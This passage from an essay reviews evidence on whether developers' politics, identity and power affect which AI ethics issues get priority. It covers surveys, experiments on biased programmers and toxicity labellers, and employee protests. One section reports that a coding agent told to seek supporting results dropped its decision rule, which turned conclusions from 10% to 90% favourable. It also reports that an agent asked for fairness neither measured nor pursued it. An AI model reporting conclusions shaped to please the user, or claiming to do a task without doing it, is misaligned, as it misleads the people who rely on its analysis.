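Even so, the interviews point to a weakness in surveys that ask only for a ranking. Three practitioners might all put privacy first, one because a customer demanded it, one because the system's design makes it easy to protect, and one because she thinks people have a right to it. They would give the same survey answer but could disagree if the customer dropped the demand. If politics influences practitioners' reasons more than their rankings, a survey could miss that influence.

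### Why findings on fairness conflict

The studies in the review by Deng and colleagues conflict on where practitioners rank fairness, which the reviewers attribute partly to setting. Setting also mattered in Jakesch and colleagues' study, where respondents ranked fairness above performance for a bank and a marketing company, but below it for a clinic and a streaming service.

The clinic result makes sense because a less accurate prediction could leave a patient untreated. Respondents may have thought it mattered little if the streaming service recommended films better to some people than to others. Healthcare practitioners could therefore rank fairness low in a survey, and banking practitioners could rank it high, even if the two groups had the same politics and identities.

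Survey results also depend on which alternatives people are offered. The same person could choose fairness over performance but privacy over fairness. The format of the question matters too, since practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did but rated it lower. And people may not follow their stated preferences at work. The practitioners in Jakesch and colleagues' study leaned towards fairness over performance, whereas many of those Boufaied and colleagues interviewed put functional features ahead of fairness.

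The samples are too narrow to show how much of the conflict comes from the people themselves. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. A study of that size can describe how individuals think about fairness, but it would include only about four conservatives if its participants resembled Miklian and Hoelscher's (derived). Deng and colleagues also stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so their review offers little evidence about teams that have since handed much of their programming to AI.

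Finally, people who rank fairness differently may not mean the same thing by it. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a fair system treats everyone equally and works equally well for everyone. In the loan example from the first section, even a perfectly accurate model approved the two groups at different rates. Someone who wants equal approval rates would choose fairness over performance, but someone who thinks the accurate model is already fair has no reason to sacrifice accuracy and might choose performance. The researchers acknowledge that they did not explore how different groups interpreted the values. Some of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives may therefore be about what fairness is, and they may differ less than the figures suggest about how much it matters.

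## Do developers' attitudes and identities change what they build?

Politics and identity explain little of how people rank values in surveys, but they could still affect the work people do. In the best experiment so far, researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit bias write less biased algorithms. Attitudes to race and equality are more clearly linked to people's responses, but mainly to what programmers say they intend to do and how people label data for AI systems. Researchers chose the task in all of these studies, so the results concern how people carry out a task, not which ethical issue they would have worked on first.

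### An experiment with 400 engineers

People usually blame biased algorithms on either the programmers or the training data, the examples from which a model learns. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared the two explanations by having about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers applied their algorithms to 20,000 people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a standardised maths test, so the researchers could check every prediction against a real score.

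About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, although 31% had worked as software engineers for household-name companies. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua also recruited 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. The researchers had hoped for 200 freelancers when they registered their plan in 2019, so the experiment produced less evidence about experienced practitioners than they intended.

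The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

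The unrepresentative data matched stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose men and women have the same average score, but most high-scoring women are missing from the data. A model trained on this data will predict low scores for women, even if its programmer is unprejudiced and makes no mistakes.

To measure bias, Cowgill and colleagues compared the algorithms' predictions with people's real scores. They also gave the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. This second test shows whether an algorithm treats otherwise identical men and women differently, but it can miss indirect bias. For example, an algorithm that ignores gender but gives part-time workers lower scores would rate both candidates in a pair the same, but could still underrate women if more women than men work part-time. Comparing its predictions with real scores would reveal this.

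The students' incentives also varied at random. Some had to reach a higher level of accuracy to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for exceeding the passing level. Their grades depended on how accurate their algorithms were for a representative population, so even students who cared nothing about fairness had a reason to correct the data. Personal values may therefore have had less influence than they would in a job where nobody rewards the correction.

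### What made the algorithms biased

Most of the bias came from the unrepresentative data, but about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers changing their behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues suggest this was because an extra hour of work achieved more. So what looks like careless programming in a biased product may partly be a response to poor data.

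The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered. It did little to reduce the consistent errors that put one group at a disadvantage. Engineers who understood the technical guidance did reduce bias, but most did not understand it, and they ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers could randomly choose who received the guidance but not who understood it, so those who reduced bias may simply have been more skilled.

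### Who wrote less biased code

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether engineers from groups underrepresented in technology were more likely to notice and reduce bias, as the sensitivity reading would predict. The data was biased against women, so female engineers had a particularly good chance to show this advantage. But the researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code.

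They found no such advantage among engineers with low implicit bias either, as measured by an implicit association test. This timed sorting task here measured how readily people connected men, rather than women, with careers. If programmers' unconscious stereotypes easily passed into their algorithms, engineers with low scores should have written fairer ones.

These results are better evidence against large differences than against small ones. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or about 116 people, so the experiment would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between men's and women's algorithms more often than not (derived). Only about 5% of the engineers, or 20 people, were Black or Latino, so even a difference of half a standard deviation could easily go undetected for them (derived). The researchers' four-page summary gives no effect sizes for these comparisons.

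The experiment also measured bias only in the finished algorithms. An engineer might have realised that high-scoring women were missing from the data but not known how to correct for it. If women noticed the problem more often than men but fixed it equally often, their algorithms would show the same bias.

VentureBeat misread the experiment as showing that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, and had to correct its article. The misreading probably came from a separate finding that prediction errors were correlated among engineers of the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, so two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same mistakes.

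### Why mixed teams can still do better

Combining the work of different people can improve it even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose two algorithms predict maths scores equally well. The errors of each have a variance of σ², which measures how widely they are scattered, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of r. If a company averages the two predictions, the error in the average is half the sum of the two errors. Its variance is therefore:

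(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + r)/2

The summary does not report the real correlations, so this example uses invented ones. If two men's errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging their predictions would reduce the variance by 10%. If a man's and a woman's errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging would reduce it by 30%. For algorithms that are typically wrong by 20 points, the typical error would fall to about 19 points for the two men and 17 for the mixed pair (derived).

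The mixed pair does better because more of their mistakes cancel out. If both men's algorithms overrate people with engineering degrees, averaging the algorithms' predictions leaves the mistake in place. If the woman's algorithm overrates people with management jobs instead, averaging its predictions with a man's partly corrects both mistakes.

However, averaging cannot remove a bias that both algorithms share. If each predicts women's scores five points too low on average, combining their predictions leaves the same five-point error. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging across groups made predictions more accurate, but this doesn't mean it made them fairer to women.

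For averaging to help, the algorithms also need to be about equally accurate. Suppose the second algorithm's errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the first's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The error variance of the average is then about 1.11 times that of the first algorithm, so the company would do better using only the first (derived). This wasn't a problem in the experiment, because averaging across gender combined equally predictive information.

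Members of a real team usually talk and then build one model, and the most senior or confident person may get their way. Cowgill and colleagues combined the predictions of engineers who had worked separately, so they did not observe what happens when men and women have to agree on a single model.

Similar reasoning could apply to finding ethical issues. If two reviewers each find 60% of the real problems in an app but always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, together they find about 65% of the problems, and if the correlation is 0.4, they find about 74% (derived). A mixed team might therefore find more problems than a uniform one even if no member is more perceptive than the others. That would support the sensitivity reading for teams but not for individuals. However, the engineers were predicting maths scores, so it is still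 an open question whether people from different backgrounds miss different ethical issues.

### What programmers say they would do about bias

Cowgill and colleagues tested implicit associations. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) studied an explicit attitude, social dominance orientation, which is how far a person favours hierarchy over equality between social groups. It differs from political conservatism, but it predicts conservatism and opposition to affirmative action.

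The researchers recruited 263 programmers in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to read one of two short texts. Some read that leading experts saw programmers' main role as technical, and that preventing bias was a job for specialised teams, governments and companies. The others read that experts saw the role as both technical and ethical, and that programmers shared responsibility for preventing bias. They all then rated nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

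Programmers who read that they were responsible reported a stronger intention to correct bias, with an average of 5.36 compared with 4.72, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations (d). But the text made a difference only to people with a higher social dominance orientation:

| Social dominance orientation | Told programmers are not responsible | Told programmers share responsibility | Effect of the text (d) |
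|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |
| Higher | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |

The two attitude groups were 1.90 points apart among programmers who read that bias was somebody else's job, and 0.68 points apart, about two-thirds less (derived), among those who read that it was partly their own. If the same happens at work, personal attitudes may matter most where a company leaves developers free to ignore bias.

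The "higher" group was less hostile to equality than its label suggests. The researchers split the sample at its median of 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a programmer who scored 3 counted as high despite leaning towards equality. The attitude questions also resembled the questions about intentions. Someone who agrees that "we should do what we can to equalize conditions for different groups" will probably also promise to protect marginalised groups, so a link between the two sets of answers is unsurprising.

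No group read a neutral text or no text at all, so it is unclear whether one text strengthened people's intentions or the other weakened them. Román Almánzar and colleagues describe both as happening. The difference matters for employers. If programmers with a higher orientation already intend to correct bias, a company mainly needs to avoid telling them it isn't their job, but if their intentions are weak to begin with, it has to persuade them.

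The bigger limitation is that participants only had to say whether they would act, without correcting anything. The study took five minutes and paid about 50 pence. Participants had just read what experts supposedly agreed on, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Acting would require the data scientist on the loan team to spend two weeks on the model, and the screen reader would still skip the submit button during that time.

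Women had a considerably lower social dominance orientation than men (2.00 compared with 3.19), but gender did not significantly change the effect of the text. The sample included only 59 women, so the study could have missed a modest difference in that effect.

### How beliefs affect the labels AI learns from

Attitudes can affect a product before any engineer starts work on the model, because many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree about the right label. For example, websites use AI to detect and sometimes remove toxic language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how people label such language.

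Researchers asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Some posts were anti-Black, some were harmless and written in African American English, and some only contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

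The higher people scored on that scale, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also found these posts less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Gender and race mattered much less. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly. Political leaning accounted for about 19% of the variation in these ratings and gender for about 3% (derived). Black participants did rate the posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale).

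Conservatives were more likely than liberals to rate posts in African American English as toxic, and people with traditional values found swearing more toxic. If conservatives were simply harder to offend, they would have given lower toxicity ratings to every kind of post. People with different politics seem to have disagreed about which posts were harmful.

Sap and colleagues repeated the study in conditions closer to a real labelling project. They had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each one. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. The researchers do not list political leaning among their significant results for these posts, so the evidence is less consistent for politics than for racist beliefs.

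The researchers then compared people's ratings with those of PerspectiveAPI, a widely used system for detecting toxic language. For anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. This doesn't prove that the people who labelled its training data held such beliefs, because a system that relies heavily on swearwords, for instance, would also give low scores to politely worded racism.

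These participants had more freedom than many paid labellers, because the researchers wanted their personal opinions and so gave them no definition of toxicity. Detailed instructions might reduce the influence of labellers' beliefs, but whoever writes the instructions has to decide what counts as toxic, so that person's beliefs could matter more.

### Researchers' politics and the analysis of shared data

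Analysing data takes longer than labelling a post and involves dozens of decisions, any of which the analyst's politics could influence. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams were given the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Most were sociologists or political scientists, but they faced choices familiar to data scientists, such as which records to include and how to define a variable.

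The teams produced 1,253 estimates of how immigration affects support for social programmes, with positive numbers meaning that it increased support. The average was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a difference that Borjas and Breznau call small. After they adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and became statistically significant (p = 0.008). A difference of 0.085 would move a team from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

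The adjusted gap seemed to come mostly from how teams set up their analyses. Borjas and Breznau identified five decisions, such as whether to count all immigrants in a country or only net migration each year, and whether to include the latest round of the survey. Combinations of these decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. None of the choices is obviously dishonest, and the data were not enough to tell whether researchers made them to get the result they preferred.

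Other participants had reviewed the teams' methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. On average, they scored moderate teams highest, anti-immigration teams second and pro-immigration teams lowest. Borjas and Breznau note that reviewers may simply have preferred conventional methods, which are not always the most accurate.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed the main result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, arguing that it depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, this could happen because the adjustment for disciplines compares teams with a similar academic make-up, so a team in a category of its own contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. The excluded estimates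 went against the idea that politics mattered, and when Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to change their conclusions. They found an effect of politics in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, while their critics found no significant effect in 81 of 84. These results depend on which models each side considered reasonable, so counting models will not settle the disagreement.

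The evidence is too fragile to show that politics changed the estimates. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so a few unusual teams could alter the result whichever side is right about the coding. The gap is also small without the disputed adjustment. Even a robust link would not prove that politics caused the difference, because nobody can randomly assign researchers their opinions about immigration.

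### When AI agents do the work

Researchers can assign an opinion to an AI agent, however, and practitioners increasingly leave data analysis to agents. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration data and question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. When the instructions included an anti-immigration outlook, both agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and final conclusions stayed the same.

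A more direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that concluded in its favour rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed. The conclusions changed because the agent left out the rule for deciding whether the results supported the hypothesis.

This could affect which ethical issues get priority. Suppose the data scientist on the loan team thinks complaints about fairness are exaggerated and asks an agent to confirm that the model treats recent immigrants fairly. The agent might calculate the error rates correctly and still report no problem. A manager who read only the conclusion would then give the issue lower priority.

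A practitioner who does care about fairness may not get much further just by asking an AI agent for it. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) tested agents by having them build models to detect skin cancer. When the instructions only asked for fairness across skin tones, one agent, AIDE, neither measured fairness nor did anything to improve it. When the instructions specified methods, two of its seven models gave extra weight to some skin-tone groups, but those two performed almost at random on patients with the darkest skin. Like the reminder in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, a general request for fairness did not remove the bias.

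Both studies of agents appeared in June 2026, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Practitioners' attitudes could then matter more, because an agent that reliably follows instructions will leave out whatever its user doesn't think to ask for.

### Carrying out a task and choosing one

None of the people in these studies could choose which ethical issue to work on, so an engineer who would have dealt with privacy first had no chance to do so. Cowgill's engineers all predicted maths scores, and Román Almánzar and colleagues asked every programmer about bias against marginalised groups. Sap's participants rated the posts they were given, and the immigration researchers could not choose their data or their hypothesis.

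More recent work with professional developers has the same limitation. For *PerspectiveCoach* (2026), researchers asked 18 front-end developers to imagine working for a large social media platform and respond to users' ethical concerns, particularly about gender-related harm. The researchers had already selected the concerns, and the exercise was about understanding them.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have let practitioners choose which of several ethical issues to fix first when they lack the time to fix them all. Politics and identity might matter more in that situation than in Cowgill's experiment, where all the engineers shared an accuracy target. A team has no such target for deciding whether to fix a screen-reader fault before a privacy fault. But many employers give engineers little choice over which issues they work on, and two engineers who would choose different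 issues might do equally good work on whichever one they were assigned.

Researchers could test this by giving each practitioner a working copy of the loan app for a day and recording which faults they found, which one they fixed first and how well they fixed it. Half would get a list of the faults at the start, and the rest would have to find them. If people from different backgrounds chose differently only when they had no list, the difference would probably lie in what they noticed. If they also chose differently with the list, they would be ranking the same faults differently.

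The researchers could also vary who is harmed. The model would make extra mistakes about recent immigrants in one version and the same number about rural applicants in another, and the fault would be equally serious and hard to fix in both. If liberal practitioners fixed it first more often when it harmed immigrants, and conservatives more often when it harmed rural applicants, that would be good evidence that politics affected their choices.

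The researchers would need about 390 liberals and 390 conservatives (derived) to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between them in a single choice. Since conservative developers seem to be scarce, it would be cheaper to select participants by their politics in advance and have each work on several apps.

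## How much say do individual developers have over which issues come first?

Individual developers can usually raise an ethical issue, but managers, clients and governments often decide whether anyone gets time to fix it. A developer's politics or identity can change priorities only where the developer has some discretion. In the Olson survey, about a quarter of the practitioners who had reported ethical issues could rarely or never intervene when they noticed one. Limited discretion also weakens the common inference that a chatbot with left-leaning answers must have left-leaning developers.

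### What happened when engineers objected

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Most of the survey respondents lived in North America or Europe, and 80 were men and ten were women. The researchers recruited partly through channels for people interested in software ethics, so their results show what can happen when an engineer has a concern, but not how common each outcome is.

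The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only one person mentioned inaccessible software, but accessibility was the second most common subject when people in the Olson survey described issues at work. This may be partly because Olson and colleagues gave people a list of issues that included accessibility but not military use, while Widder and colleagues gave no list.

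Engineers found it harder to resolve a concern the more of the business it called into question.

| Subject of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation of construction cranes seemed to be wrong | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | Rounding a property's GPS coordinates could wrongly deny its owner insurance | The client refused a fix, and the engineer quit after his manager threatened to fire him |
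| A whole product | An engineer suspected that telecoms software was helping a government agency to track people | He felt powerless because the product was already in use |
| The organisation's purpose | A company made its money from payday loans | The engineer saw no point in objecting, since the founders would have had to close the business |

The same engineer raised the first two concerns, so a difference in values cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. After several serious crane accidents, everyone involved was anxious about mistakes and wanted to hear about them. But when the engineer suggested to the insurance client that the software return a "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them, she told him she didn't care. He had once lost belongings in a flood. That experience helped him see why a wrong answer mattered, which fits the sensitivity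 reading, but it gave him no power over the decision.

Managers sometimes agreed with a concern and still gave it low priority. One boss wanted an app to show where employees were, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. An engineer proposed turning the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. The boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings but rejected the change as too much work, so he and the engineer might have given the same answers in a survey of ethical values.

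Engineers could have more success by presenting an ethical concern as a business one. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying people's faces would lead to surveillance, so he persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team lacked the staff for the harder task. His values changed the product, but a colleague who heard only the staffing argument would have had no reason to notice. Some respondents in the Olson survey who saw no influence from politics or identity may have missed influence of this kind.

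Others resisted more directly. An engineer whose employer wanted to get past spam filters deliberately built a system that worked badly. Another refused to put hospital patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to write him up or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, while a client cancelled a project after a contractor left. One employer made such confrontations unnecessary by letting anyone opt out of military projects.

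Money and immigration status affected who could take these risks. One interviewee could afford to leave a job because of a life insurance payment after a father's death. Another pointed out that when Indian engineers on H-1B visas leave or lose a job, they often have to find a new employer quickly or leave the United States. Identity can therefore affect which issues get priority without changing anyone's opinions. For example, a recent immigrant on the loan team might be the person most worried about the model's mistakes but least able to insist on fixing them.

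Respondents found it harder to speak up under hostile or authoritarian managers, but some also found it harder under friendly ones. One interviewee found it easier to raise concerns while working remotely, because he cared less what his manager thought of him.

Another participant argued that engineers had a duty to be stubborn about ethics because they could always find another job and the work could not get done without them. That argument depends on engineers being hard to replace. Widder and colleagues mention layoffs between their survey and its publication, and AI agents that write code may weaken engineers' position further. Collective action might strengthen it, but only two participants mentioned unions.

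### Deadlines, investors and the ability to intervene

Olson and colleagues asked a broader group of practitioners what their company considered most when developing new features. Of 180 respondents, 103 (57%) chose high quality standards, 30 chose user satisfaction, 25 chose investors' expectations and 22 chose deadlines. The quality option listed performance, safety and accessibility as examples, so some respondents who chose it may have been thinking of ethical issues.

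The researchers then asked how this priority had affected the way teams considered ethical issues. Where deadlines came first, 14 of 22 people (64%) said the priority interfered, as did 14 of 25 (56%) where investors came first. With groups this small, the true shares could plausibly be from 43% to 80% for deadlines and from 37% to 73% for investors (derived). Both groups reported significantly more interference than people whose companies put quality first. This difference is partly built into the question, because a company that puts safety and accessibility first is already considering two ethical issues.

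A related result is unreliable. Olson and colleagues say people at deadline-first companies reported "almost significantly" more ethical issues than people at quality-first companies, and print Z = 3.59 with a p-value of 0.08. These numbers don't match, because a Z of 3.59 implies a p-value of about 0.0003, or 0.002 after correcting for the six possible comparisons between four groups (derived). The same Z appears beside the result on interference, where the printed p-value does fit, so this may be another copying error. There is reasonable evidence that practitioners see deadlines as getting in the way of ethics, but not that deadline-first companies have more ethical issues.

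Only people who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software answered most of the questions about power:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Felt that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| Could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues | 23 of 122 (19%) |
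| Thought that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 (27%, derived) |

Most of these practitioners said they had at least some influence. But "intervene" could mean anything from reporting a fault to stopping a release, and people tend to remember the occasions when someone listened. Those who shared their views more often also reported more influence on the product (a correlation of 0.585). Olson and colleagues suggest that being ignored discourages people from speaking up. The correlation may also arise because senior practitioners both share their views more often and have more influence.

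Underrepresented groups did not report having less say. Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views influenced the product. As elsewhere in this survey, these gaps may reflect differences between countries.

If individual discretion matters, practitioners should see more influence from politics and identity at companies where individuals can intervene more easily. Olson and colleagues collected answers that could be used to test this but did not report the comparison.

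Research on AI teams also suggests that practitioners often lack the authority to put ethics first. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI work. More recent studies describe companies adopting formal policies, mandatory checklists and oversight boards. A checklist can guarantee that a team tests for accessibility even if nobody on the team cares about it, but it also gives more discretion to whoever writes it.

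Powerful institutions may also influence what practitioners consider an ethical issue. *Responsible for Whom?*, a preliminary analysis of 85,480 research papers from 2018 to 2025, found that terms such as "safety" and "risk" spread much faster than terms such as "race" and "labor". It attributes this to the institutions with the most money and standing, but word counts cannot show who caused the change.

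### A government instruction

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, only if they are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Under the order, DEI includes changing the race or sex of people in images and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Trump called the target "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

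The order covers only what the government buys. Vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. But if a vendor breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, an agency can end its contract and charge it for removing the system. A company that sells the same model to everybody might therefore change it for everybody.

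Later documents softened the instruction, though not consistently. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause that named DEI again. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that officials might treat testing for demographic bias as forbidden ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

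The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, drops most of the language about neutrality. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to keep an LLM's factual answers accurate and objective (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon has kept the original principles. On 20 October it sent its buyers templates for enforcing them and called compliance mandatory (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

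The Trump administration's politics set the priority in this case. A liberal engineer and a conservative one on the same Pentagon contract would face the same requirements, and either might have to document a model's neutrality before working on a problem they considered more urgent. Companies also had some influence, since GSA removed most uses of a phrase that several had criticised. Developers may also keep some discretion over how to comply. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models, which means someone at the company chooses the test questions.

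### Employee protests

In 2025, Microsoft employees protested the Israeli military's use of the company's products, including its cloud service, Azure. According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, 1,527 employees signed a petition by a group called No Azure for Apartheid. Activists also occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four employees.

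On 25 September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some services. *Microsoft trims service to Israel over Gaza surveillance* (ARY News, 2025) quotes Microsoft president Brad Smith telling employees that the company does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". Smith said the company acted after reviewing a Guardian report of 6 August about the storage of Palestinians' phone calls, according to *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

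Employees had been protesting for months when that report appeared, so protest alone had not been enough to cause the cut-off, though it may have made Microsoft more willing to investigate. The protesters' politics helped put the issue on the agenda, but executives decided how to respond, and they acted on a narrower principle. The protesters objected to the company's ties with the Israeli military, whereas the cut-off covered only certain services used by one intelligence unit. An executive could oppose mass surveillance of civilians without sharing the protesters' view of Israel.

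At Google, employees failed to stop a military contract in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to prevent the company from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and drafted limits for government contracts, but he says the company never evaluated his proposal. Google announced the deal in April. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a director left over the company's military contracts. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

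At Google, the executives' willingness to work with the Pentagon set the priority, even though some of the objectors were senior or could reach senior people. Both protests were about customers and whole lines of business, the issues on which the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study also had the least success. Resignations may also make later protests less likely. If the strongest opponents of military work keep leaving, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with it, and a survey of them would find less concern.

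### Does a chatbot's political slant reveal its developers' politics?

In an Institute for Futures Studies press release, Niels Selling argued that technology workers have much more influence on product design than employees in other industries. He cited ChatGPT's alertness to racism and sexism as an example of employees' values influencing a product, but the press release gives no evidence that those values caused ChatGPT's answers.

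Even if everybody agreed that a chatbot leaned left, several other causes could explain it:

| Possible cause | How it could make a chatbot lean left | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The books, news and websites it learned from lean left | The lean is present before any human feedback |
| Human raters | People who score sample answers prefer left-leaning ones | Copies trained on different raters' scores give different answers |
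| Company policy | Managers want to avoid offending customers | The lean changes when managers rewrite the policy |
| Legal risk | Lawyers fear claims of discrimination | Answers are most cautious on subjects covered by law |
| Government pressure | Officials demand or forbid certain content | Answers change after a new rule, especially in versions sold to that government |
| Staff politics | Liberal employees write instructions and choose tests that suit their views | Employees with different politics, working under the same policy, produce different answers |

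More than one of these could be true at once. A company with no liberal employees might still test its chatbot for racial bias because a state law requires it. The slant might also come from a reseller rather than the original developer, since companies that resell an LLM can add their own instructions and filters. Vought's guidance suggests that agencies ask about such changes and any made to comply with foreign regulations.

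A left lean is therefore only weak evidence of staff influence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that employees' politics noticeably affect a chatbot, and that chatbots would lean left 90% of the time if those politics mattered and 75% of the time if they didn't, because of the other causes. Seeing a left-leaning chatbot should raise that person's estimate from 50% to only about 55%. These figures are invented, but the estimate will barely change whenever a left lean is nearly as likely without staff influence as with it.

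Developers can test their own models for political slant. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A developer could ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it, then compare the quality of the answers and the number of warnings in each. Repeating the test on a new version would show whether the slant had changed, but not what caused it, because left-leaning training text and left-leaning employees could lead to the same answers.

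A developer could learn more by running the test at each stage of training. Suppose a model scores six points left of neutral after learning from text, ten after human raters have scored its answers, and seven once it has a system prompt. Most of the lean would then come from the text, with the raters increasing it and the system prompt reducing it. These scores wouldn't show which people were responsible, because raters may be outside contractors following guidelines that employees wrote, managers approved and lawyers amended.

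In the executive order's main example, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because its training put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. Even if that explanation is right, the requirements could have come from liberal engineers, cautious executives or a marketing team that wanted the product to appeal to customers everywhere.

It is still plausible that employees' politics matter. Executives can't review every guideline, sample answer and test question, so employees make many small choices. If most employees lean the same way, the effects of those choices could add up. Experiments have shown that people's beliefs affect whether they label text as toxic. Technology leaders are also more conservative than their employees, so a left lean in a product is unlikely to come from the leaders' own politics, although they might approve it for commercial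 or legal reasons.

Employees could also influence a slant they did not create. If a chatbot picks up a left lean from its training text, a mostly liberal team may not notice because the answers seem reasonable to them, or they may notice but decide to deal with racist answers first. In both cases their politics would affect which issue got priority, but nobody could tell this from the finished chatbot.

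A company could test for staff influence directly. It could ask liberal and conservative employees to write separate guidelines for raters under the same company policy, then train a copy of one model with each set. Judges who didn't know which copy was which would compare the answers. The company could also run the test with both a one-page policy and a fifty-page policy to measure how much detailed rules reduce the influence of employees' politics.

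## When is the influence of politics or identity a bias?

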